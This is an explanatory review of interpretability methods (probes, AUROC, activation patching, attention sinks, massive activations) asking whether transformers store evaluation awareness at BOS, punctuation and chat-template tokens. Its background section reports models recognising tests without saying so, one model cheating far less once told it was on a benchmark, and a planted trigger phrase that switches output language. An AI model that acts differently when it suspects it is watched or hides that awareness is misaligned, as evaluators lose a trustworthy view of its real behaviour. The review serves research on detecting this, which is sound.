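# Do transformers store global context such as evaluation awareness at sink, register and delimiter tokens?

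## Background: token positions, probes and evaluation awareness

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits its input into small units called tokens and keeps a separate internal vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Many tokens carry no content, such as the marker that opens an input, commas, line breaks, and the fixed tokens a chat program places around each message. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have found that the vectors at these tokens can still hold information about the surrounding text.

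Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it faces a test rather than real use. Developers try to detect it because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently with real users, which would make the test a poor guide to its behavior in real use. One way to detect it is to apply a small classifier, called a probe, to the model's internal vectors. Developers have to apply the probe at particular tokens, even though the recognition, if it exists inside the model, concerns the whole input.

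### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand or more. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, while punctuation marks and line breaks often have their own tokens. The vocabulary also contains special tokens that mark the start of the input or the boundary between messages. Each token occupies one position, and positions are numbered from left to right.

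The model turns each token into a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at a position is that position's residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as the central pathway for information in a transformer: each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds the update to what was already there. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, write $a_\ell^i(x)$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, given the prompt $x$. In that notation a layer does roughly this:

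$$a_\ell^i = a_{\ell-1}^i + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions, so any information the vector at a full stop holds about the sentence before it came through attention.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

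### Attention

An attention layer consists of many heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The value at $j$ is what it takes. With $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the head's output $o_i$ are

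$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

A further matrix maps $o_i$ back to full length, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each $i$ sum to one. Suppose a position can read three positions, with match scores of 2, 0 and 0. The first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two share the remaining 21%. If all three scores are −10, a bad match everywhere, each position still gets a third. A head must therefore distribute all its weight even when no position matches well. This constraint is part of the usual explanation of attention sinks, which are positions that draw a disproportionate share of attention from many others.

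Models differ in which positions the sums run over. With causal attention, position $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so $j$ and $m$ stop at $i$. Most language models use causal attention because they generate text from left to right and must predict each token from the ones before it. With bidirectional attention, the sums cover the whole input. Image transformers usually use bidirectional attention. They cut a picture into patches, treat each patch as a token, and let every patch attend to every other.

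The difference matters for global properties, meaning facts about the whole input, such as its sentiment, its harmfulness or whether it is a test. Any position in a bidirectional model could hold such a fact, even the first, but the first position in a causal model can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows. A finding about image models therefore needs to be retested in language models.

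### One chat prompt, position by position

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template adds markers that show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. The table shows how a typical template would format the user message "List three prime numbers." Markers vary between templates, and many templates also insert a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before the user's message.

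| Position | Token | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the start of the input (BOS token) | non-content |
| 2 | marker that opens a turn | non-content, template |
| 3 | the role name "user" | non-content, template |
| 4 | line break | non-content, template |
| 5 | "List" | content |
| 6 | "three" | content |
| 7 | "prime" | content |
| 8 | "numbers" | content |
| 9 | full stop | non-content, punctuation |
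| 10 | marker that closes a turn | non-content, turn boundary |
| 11 | line break | non-content, turn boundary |
| 12 | marker that opens a turn | non-content, turn boundary |
| 13 | the role name "assistant" | non-content, turn boundary |
| 14 | line break | non-content, turn boundary |

Only four of the fourteen positions hold a token with information about the message's subject. The model uses the vector at position 14 to produce the first token of its reply, at position 15.

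"Non-content" describes the token, not the vector. The line breaks at positions 4 and 14 are the same token, but their vectors can differ enormously because position 14 can attend to the entire message and position 4 to none of it. The vectors at positions 1 to 4 are identical for every message a user might type into this template, so they can't carry information about prime numbers or about whether the request comes from a benchmark. A system prompt would change this, because the markers after it could hold whatever it revealed about the setting. From position 9 onwards, every position has access to the full request.

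### Linear probes and AUROC

To train a linear probe, researchers collect prompts with known labels, run them through the model, save the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and fit a linear classifier to the saved vectors. A common choice is logistic regression, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) applies in the form

$$P(y=1 \mid a) = \sigma(w^\top a).$$

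Here $a$ is the saved vector, $w$ holds one learned weight for each entry of $a$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

A simpler method skips the fitting and uses the difference in means. Heidari and colleagues take it over from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggests deployment ("You are talking to a real user:") and its partner suggests a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). With $x_k^+$ for the deployment prompt in pair $k$, $x_k^-$ for the evaluation prompt, and the superscript $-1$ for the last position, the direction at layer $\ell$ is

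$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(a_\ell^{-1}(x_k^+) - a_\ell^{-1}(x_k^-)\right), \qquad \hat v_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}.$$

The score of a new prompt is the projection of its activation onto that direction, $s_\ell(x) = a_\ell^{-1}(x)^\top \hat v_\ell$. Under this sign convention, a high score means the prompt looks like deployment and a low score means it looks like a test.

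The method also works on unpaired prompts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) averages the vectors for reasoning prompts and those for factual-recall prompts separately, then subtracts one average from the other to get a single direction. It also fits a full logistic-regression probe to the same vectors. If that direction separates the classes as well as the probe does, one direction is a fair description of the difference, at least for that model and dataset.

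A logistic regression probe has thousands of weights, so with only a few dozen training prompts it can fit almost any labelling, even a random one. Good performance on those prompts is therefore little evidence that the probe works. Researchers instead score it on prompts it was not trained on, usually by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose a higher score means that a prompt looks more like an evaluation, and three evaluation prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 while two ordinary prompts score 0.5 and 0.2. The evaluation prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards.

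An AUROC of 1 means that the two conditions are "perfectly linearly separable" at that layer (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026). The model's later computation may still not use the information, as the paper's title suggests.

### Evaluation awareness, spoken and unspoken

Evaluation awareness is verbalized when the model writes, in its answer or in the reasoning before it, that the situation looks like a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) defines unverbalized evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not cause the model to acknowledge the test in writing.

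Researchers have measured evaluation awareness by asking the model whether it is being tested, by having a second model search the reasoning text for spontaneous remarks about testing, and by reading internal vectors. Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking changes the input, so a correct answer does not show whether the model had already recognized the test. They also note that spontaneous remarks give only a lower bound on awareness, and that when their rate falls, the model may be recognizing fewer tests or mentioning them less often.

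The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a case in which asking and counting gave opposite results. Donnelly and colleagues cite its figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reproduces the institute's own summary. The institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot of the model, mainly to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach from an earlier round, in which the model plays a research assistant inside a leading AI company. The institute also examines whether the model tends to distinguish such simulations from deployment, and whether it is able to.

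| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the evaluation unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the evaluation out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 brought up the test about a fifth as often as Opus 4.5, but when asked, it identified the test more than three times as often (45.5% versus 12.5%). This difference probably overstates the gain in skill, because a model can raise its score just by answering "evaluation" more readily, and the institute's summary doesn't include a false-alarm rate on real conversations. Making the model choose between two conversations removes most of this effect, and AUROC is based on the same kind of comparison. On this task, the gain was much smaller, from 72% to 80%.

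Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 is adept at telling evaluations from deployment but "is not consistently forthright about this awareness". The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because the model might have recognized the evaluation only when it was asked. How often the model remarks on being tested also depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, saw so much verbalized awareness in early checkpoints of the same model that it declined to give a formal assessment.

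If the text cannot settle whether a model has recognized a test, the internal vectors are the obvious place to look. How much this recognition changes behaviour seems to vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found no significant change when they told agents that they were in an evaluation. Telling the agents what the evaluation measured did shift their success rates, up or down depending on whether the stated objective was correct.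 It may therefore be worth looking for a representation of what the test measures, as well as of whether there is a test.

Anthropic already reports internal readings of this kind. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that the company's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

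These readings come from particular token positions, which differ between studies. Heidari and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, position 14 in the example above. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled 50 random tokens from each of the model's completions and counted the model as aware if any of them showed a sign of it. Donnelly and colleagues read 11 points spread over the input, the reasoning and the output. Causal attention gives the last position access to everything before it, but the model need not have copied any given fact there. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in making the usual argument for the last token, that causal attention ensures this position has gathered information from the entire input. The model could instead detect at "numbers" that the request resembles a benchmark item, store that information at the full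 stop or the closing marker, and retrieve it at later positions through attention. This leaves open whether a transformer would store the fact that its input is a test at the words that reveal it or at the tokens without content that come after them.

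## What it means for a position to store a fact about the whole input

Suppose a researcher reports that a chat model stores the fact "this is a test" at the line break just before its reply. The report could mean any of four things:

1. The vector at the line break varies with the fact, so it differs between tests and live use.
2. The fact is decodable there, so a probe can recover it from the vector.
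3. Later positions read the fact from there through attention.
4. The model's behaviour depends on what the vector holds about the fact.

Everything else on the list requires variation. If a vector is the same in tests and in live use, no probe or later position can use it to distinguish the two, and it can't make the reply differ between them. Even when the vector does vary, a probe may decode a fact that the model never reads from that position, or miss one that affects behaviour from there.

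### Where causal attention lets the fact be

One limit on variation follows from the architecture alone. In a model with causal attention, the vector at position $i$ is a function of tokens 1 to $i$ and nothing else. Before the first layer, it depends only on token $i$ and its place in the sequence. Now suppose that after layer $\ell-1$ the vector at every position $j$ depends only on tokens 1 to $j$. At layer $\ell$, the attention update at position $i$ combines vectors from positions $j \le i$, and the MLP works on position $i$ alone. So, writing $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, for every layer

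$$a_\ell^i = f_\ell^i(t_1, \dots, t_i).$$

*Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) gives a formula for one layer of causal attention, in which a position's output depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The same limit holds when layers are stacked. A BOS token that starts every input therefore has the same activations whatever follows it.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tested what happens without this limit. At a single layer they let the BOS token attend to the whole prompt, and left attention causal everywhere else. To measure variation they used dispersion, the average distance of the vectors $x_n$ from their mean $\bar x$ over $N$ inputs, divided by the length of the mean:

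$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar x\rVert}{\lVert \bar x\rVert}.$$

In two vision-language models, dispersion at the BOS token was close to zero under ordinary causal attention. After the change, it matched that of an ordinary prompt token in one model and exceeded it in the other. The BOS vector could also be used to identify which of 500 prompts it came from, with up to 68% accuracy in one model and 97% in the other, compared with 0.2% by chance. The BOS token can evidently store detailed information about a prompt, but under causal attention it receives none.

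The same argument shows which positions could store information about a framing sentence. For example, two prompts could both contain the task "List three prime numbers." and differ only in the framing sentence, which is "This is a test." in one and "This is live use." in the other. If each word and full stop is one token, both framing sentences have five tokens, and the first two are the same. With the chat template from the previous section, the positions are as follows.

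| Place of the framing sentence | Identical in both prompts | Can differ | Non-content positions that can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message, before the task | 1–6 | 7–19 | full stops at 9 and 14, turn boundary at 15–19 |
| User message, after the task | 1–11 | 12–19 | full stop at 14, turn boundary at 15–19 |
| System prompt | 1–6 | 7–24 | full stops at 9 and 19, template tokens at 10–14, turn boundary at 20–24 |

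When the framing comes last, the vectors at "prime" and at the full stop after "numbers" are identical in both prompts, so no probe could detect the framing from them.

Differences at positions 7 and 8 in the first row are poor evidence of storage, because the words themselves differ there ("a test" and "live use"). Differences at later positions, where both prompts have the same token, are better evidence. The two sentences should also have the same number of tokens. Otherwise every later token shifts, and the vectors may differ only because their positions do.

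Later positions can read what a layer writes at a full stop only from the next layer onward. If the fact first appears at that full stop after the final layer, a probe may decode it perfectly, but no later layer can carry it to the reply.

### Variation and decodability

Zero dispersion rules out storage, but positive dispersion is weak evidence for it, because the vector at a full stop will vary with the topic, the language and much else. Comparing paired prompts like the two above removes most of this variation. Dispersion can also look too small, because a few huge constant entries (massive activations) inflate the length of the mean and can hide a small part that varies with the input.

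A position can also matter a great deal even if its vector is the same for every input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that, for a model trained with a BOS token at the start of every input, leaving the token out at inference raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The model depends heavily on that vector, even though the vector carries no information about the text. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) trained gates that set how much computation each token receives, and found that the gates in early layers give more to the BOS token and punctuation. Stored information about the text could explain this for punctuation but not for the BOS token, and the gates don't show what the vectors hold.

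Decodability is a stronger claim, and a probe tests it directly, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information at that layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) generated 28 research-planning dialogues between speakers at four levels of expertise, which was evident only from how they talked. They then read Llama-3.3-70B's activations at the position just before its next turn. A probe for the partner's expertise reached 79% accuracy at layer 8, against 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They also took two dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise, added the difference between their activations at a chosen layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer. The result was 0.01 from layer 8 and 0.86 from layer 36, where 1 means all of it. Some of that rise probably comes from the method, since a difference added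 near the end has fewer layers in which to fade. Still, a comparison of final-layer activations that used no probe placed the transition in the same range of layers.

A probe can also miss a fact that the model uses. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model with a planted Latin trigger phrase that switches its output from English to French. Through layers 17 to 26, probes for French classified vectors from triggered prompts as English, although corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch. The researchers had trained the probes on ordinary French and English sentences, so a probe trained on the trigger might well have detected the switch. A probe for evaluation awareness has the same weakness if it is trained on prompts that explicitly mention a test and then applied to prompts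 that only imply one.

Even a successful probe doesn't show which parts of the vector affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a True/False probe into separate features and finds that the features most aligned with the probe aren't necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers. Features chosen by both alignment and activation strength changed behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen by alignment alone.

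### Reading: attention weight times value

A large attention weight on a position does not prove that later positions read information from it. In the attention formula, position $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$, so a large weight on a tiny value vector delivers almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) demonstrated this in BERT, a bidirectional language model, where special tokens and punctuation received very large weights but generally made small contributions. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports a similar gap in the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average but makes only 0.142 of the contribution, by a measure that also accounts for the value vector's direction.

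Weight times value measures how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, whatever the content. For two prompts $A$ and $B$ that differ only in the fact of interest, the change in the contribution is more useful, and it splits into two parts:

$$\alpha^A_{ij} v^A_j - \alpha^B_{ij} v^B_j = \alpha^A_{ij}\,(v^A_j - v^B_j) + (\alpha^A_{ij} - \alpha^B_{ij})\, v^B_j .$$

The part with $v^A_j - v^B_j$ is information held at position $j$. The rest comes from a change in how strongly position $i$ attends to $j$. The value at a fixed BOS token never changes, so only this attention term can be nonzero there. A head might attend to the BOS token less in tests than in live use, and the difference could affect the reply. But the BOS token would not be storing that information, which would come from the query at position $i$ or from competing keys at other positions.

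Researchers can also intervene on how output positions read from an earlier position. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes two ways to do this in a transformer that generates two-digit answers. The researchers set the attention scores from the output positions to an input digit to $-10^9$, which makes the weights zero after the softmax. In a separate experiment, they replaced the digit's keys and values with those from another prompt to see whether the answer changed to match. Blocking attention tests whether the output depends on reading the digit's position directly, and swapping keys and values tests what information is read there. Both can miss a fact that reached the output through some other position.

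### Dependence: mean substitution and activation patching

Mean substitution replaces the vector at a position with its average over many inputs. If the reply changes, it depended on input-specific information at that position. At a fixed BOS token, the average equals the original vector, so the substitution changes nothing, as it should for a position that holds no information about the input. Substituting zeros there could severely disrupt the model without revealing anything about storage. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also prefer the mean in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

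The effect of substituting an average depends on which inputs are averaged. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats any such replacement as a dose of the original signal, where 1 leaves it intact, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. If nine in ten of the averaged inputs are tests, the dose for a test prompt is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves most of the signal in place. For a live prompt it is −0.8, which comes close to fully inverting the signal. Averaging equal numbers of test and live prompts gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal.

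Activation patching replaces a vector with one from a second prompt instead of an average. The researcher runs the "test" prompt and saves its vectors, then runs the "live use" prompt, overwrites the vector at one position and layer with the saved one, and checks whether the reply becomes more like the reply to the "test" prompt. Mean substitution removes everything specific to the input at that position, including its topic, whereas patching between paired prompts changes only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the vector is sufficient to produce it, while copying the other way tests whether the original vector is necessary.

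*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows why patching and removal can disagree even in a simple model where components add up to a score. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while removing it changes the score by its whole contribution on one of them, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

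Results also depend on the layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count objects and examined its CLS token, which has no content of its own and is used to read out the model's answer. A probe recovered the count from this token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing to the token, which would weaken an early patch. In the middle layers, patching positions that showed an object could change the count from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from those positions. A positive patching result can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier work in which a patch changed behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, not the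 one that normally carried the feature.

### A fact copied to several positions

All of these tests look at one position at a time, which is a problem if the model keeps several copies of the fact. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured a case of this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images and uses causal attention over the text. Each image had four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the question asked, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model had to produce the letter right after the colon.

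When the model processes the shape word, it works out which panel to look at. It needs the result eight positions later, at the colon. Seven tokens lie between the shape word and the colon: the question mark, the end-of-turn marker, two line breaks, two tokens for the assistant's role and the word "Answer". Patching the whole vector at any one of these tokens, at any layer, never changed the answer. On that evidence alone, none of the seven stores the panel's location. The researchers then blocked attention to the shape word.

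| Positions that could not attend to the shape word | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| The colon only | 99.7% |
| The seven tokens in between only | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |

With both routes blocked, the model did about as well as random guessing among four panels. So the location also travels through the tokens in between, and either route is nearly enough alone. The letter also has a backup route. Blocking the colon's view of the image left 98.5% of answers correct, and blocking the view from the seven tokens left 96.4%. Blocking the seven tokens and also the 32 attention heads that normally fetch the letter at the colon left 2.6%. A panel's location is a much narrower fact than "this is a test", but the experiment shows that a run of mostly template tokens can carry a result that no single-position patch detects.

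Whether patching one copy changes the model's behaviour depends on how the model combines the copies. Suppose three positions each add 1 to a score in tests and subtract 1 in live use, and the model behaves as if in a test when the total is positive. Patching one position of a live prompt raises the total from −3 to −1, so the behaviour doesn't change until a second position is patched and the total reaches 1. Now suppose there are only two copies, each adding 2 in tests and 0 in live use, and the total must exceed 1. Patching either copy into a live prompt is enough to change the behaviour, but removing either from a test prompt leaves a total of 2, so the behaviour stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the second arrangement as an OR gate, and note that some attention heads act as backups for others.

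The remedy is to patch several positions together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much single patches can miss, for model components in general. A cubic formula relating two components to the output has ten coefficients, but when one component depends linearly on the other, patching them one at a time can determine only seven. With five components, it determines 16 of 56. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching both components at once made the predicted interaction over ten times more visible, in mean square. Interactions aren't always large, though. In the median run on one well-studied GPT-2 circuit, changing an earlier attention head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of that effect's typical size.

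### The last position before the output

The final line break of a prompt has the opposite problem, because it passes most of these tests too easily. If "this is a test" changes the first token of the reply, the vector that produces that token must vary with the framing, and patching it at a late enough layer will change the reply. Both results can occur even if the model has not kept the fact, because the vector may hold only the choice of the next word.

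Gandikota and colleagues could separate these possibilities because their paired runs used different images and questions, so each kind of content would produce a different letter. Patching the colon had almost no effect up to layer 20 of 36. From layer 23 to layer 29, the model mostly answered with the letter that its own image showed in the panel the other run had selected. From layer 30 on, it repeated the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases. The colon position therefore held which panel to read and, a few layers later, only which letter to write. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) also reports that a late patch replaces the whole computation, so the other prompt's answer appears even though the patch transferred nothing of interest. Removing information at the last position is no more specific. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted that position, the language switch stopped, but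 the model's general abilities suffered too.

A stricter test is whether later positions read the fact from the final line break. Once the model produces its first token, the line break is no longer the last position, and every later token of the reply can attend to it. Researchers could block that attention, or patch the line break while holding the first word of the reply constant, and see whether the rest of the reply changes. If later tokens instead retrieve the fact from the framing sentence each time, the line break only helped choose the first word. This test matters particularly for claims about the turn boundary, which includes this line break.

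## Attention sinks in language models

The first position in a prompt draws far more attention than any other. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token, BOS, in a typical prompt. That token's vector is the same for every prompt, so it holds no information about the text. Full stops, line breaks and a few other tokens can also become sinks, and some come late enough in a prompt to hold information about it.

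Researchers described heavy attention to seemingly meaningless tokens as early as 2019, under names such as "null attention" and "no-op". The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues (2023), who wanted to run language models on endless streams of text. A streaming model can save memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026), the model worked until the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and then its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens in memory solved the problem, although they contributed almost nothing to the meaning.

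### How a sink forms

A head with nothing useful to read must still place its weight somewhere. It can avoid adding noise if one position has a key that matches almost every query and a value close to zero. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found both properties at the first token of LLaMA3-8B. They split the match between a query and a key into lengths and an angle:

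$$q \cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\theta .$$

The first token gets the highest attention score from most queries because the angle between its key and those queries is so small. Its key is also much shorter than average, which lowers the score, but the small angle more than makes up for this. The token's value vector is much shorter than average too. Gu and colleagues therefore compare the sink to a key bias, a fixed extra key that absorbs attention and contributes little to the output.

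*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that once a sink has formed, most match scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while the sink's are slightly positive. Suppose a head can read 99 ordinary positions, each with a score of −5, and a sink with a score of 1. The sink gets about 80% of the weight, and each of the others gets about 0.2%. If the sink's value vector is a twentieth as long as an ordinary one, the head's whole output is at most about a quarter as long as an ordinary value vector. If one of the 99 positions scores 5 instead, that position gets 98% of the weight, and the head copies its value vector almost unchanged.

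*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token, which has the shortest value vector. The attention BOS receives therefore depends on the text, although its own vector does not.

The first position gets its unusual key because it can attend only to itself. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the process in Llama models after removing the BOS token, so that an ordinary token came first. At this position, which they call position zero, attention returns the position's own value vector. Every later position gets a weighted average of several value vectors, which partly cancel out. In a simplified model, each value vector has length 1 and cosine similarity $c$ with a shared direction, and is otherwise random. With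 attention weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert o\rVert^2 = c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

At position zero the only weight is 1, so the length is 1. With $c = 0.5$ and four equal weights, the length is about 0.66. The length also falls in real models. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average drops from 0.87 at position zero to 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64. The MLPs in the first two layers then amplify the signal at position zero into a very long vector, which points in almost the same direction whatever the first token is.

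Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier positions was enough to turn it into a sink. A token can thus become a sink without access to the earlier context, which is hard to explain if sinks exist to summarize the context.

The meaning of the text also has little effect on attention sinks. Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate, the share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, the rate was 99% for natural text and 91% for random tokens. It dropped to zero for one token repeated throughout, because every position then has the same vector. Sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters, and chat models had rates similar to their base versions.

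### Massive activations hold constants

The sink's vector is very long because a few of its entries are very large. Sun and colleagues call an entry a massive activation if its size is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. They ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B and found that at most four of the about 40,000 entries at a layer were massive. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Massive activations always appeared in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They emerged abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

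To find out what these entries do, Sun and colleagues replaced each one with either zero or its average over 100 text sequences. They did this once, at the layer where the entries first appear, and let the rest of the computation continue. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
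|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm. The models evidently can't work without the massive activations, but they lose nothing if these are identical for every input. The activations naturally vary little between inputs. Across the 100 sequences, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the mean.

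*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced the constants to a few rows of weights in a single early MLP. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing five of these rows in each of two matrices, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, raised average perplexity from 8.2 to 122.7. Keeping those rows and zeroing the rest of both matrices raised it only to 21.0.

Setting massive activations to their means doesn't change the thousands of other entries in the vector, which at a full stop could still hold information about the preceding sentence. But that information would be hard for attention to use, because LLaMA models divide each vector by its root-mean-square size before every attention layer. Suppose a full stop in LLaMA2-7B has only the two smallest of the four massive activations, about 800 and 480. Among 4,096 entries, these two alone give a root-mean-square size of about 15, so an ordinary entry of 0.2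 shrinks to about 0.014. At an ordinary position, the root-mean-square size would be about 0.3 if the entries followed a bell curve, and the same entry would become about 0.7. Information in the ordinary entries would therefore be about fifty times weaker at the sink when it reaches the keys and values.

This weakening does not affect a probe in the same way, because a probe can give small entries large weights. A researcher could therefore decode a fact at a sink even if later positions barely read it from there, at least until the massive activations fade in the last few layers.

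Sun and colleagues also looked at what later positions read from the sinks. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sinks in LLaMA2-7B were "Summer" and the first full stop. Their contribution to the attention output was nearly identical at every position and looked very similar for other inputs. This tests storage more directly than the perplexity figures do, but the comparison was visual and could miss small differences between inputs.

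### Why a model might need sinks

If sinks hold constants, training must favour them for some reason other than storing context. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* proposes that they prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends the vectors at different positions, and too much blending over many layers would make them all alike. The paper derives an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can alter the final vector at a later position. The bound sums over all routes through the layers between the two positions, and each route contributes the product of its attention weights. A route through three layers with weights of 0.5 contributes 0.125, but if sinks take most of the attention and reduce those weights to 0.1, it contributes 0.001.

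The researchers changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the effect spread. It spread much more without the BOS token. This result is hard to interpret, because removing a token the model normally relies on may disrupt it in other ways. In a cleaner experiment, the researchers trained small models on the same amount of text with different context lengths. All reached similar losses, but sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 tokens and much stronger at longer ones. Larger models also have stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the BOS token more than 80% of their attention is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

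A constant vector is enough for this purpose. On this account, attention to the sink limits the spread of information, including any signal that the prompt is a test.

### Which positions become sinks

| Sink | Examples | What its vector can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| BOS token at the start | Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, Gemma 7B | nothing in the text |
| First token, where there is no BOS token | Qwen, Pythia | that token only |
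| First full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B | the text up to that token |
| More punctuation, and words such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-2 | the text up to that token |
| Secondary sinks, which form in middle layers | many Qwen-based models | the text up to that token, possibly the whole prompt |

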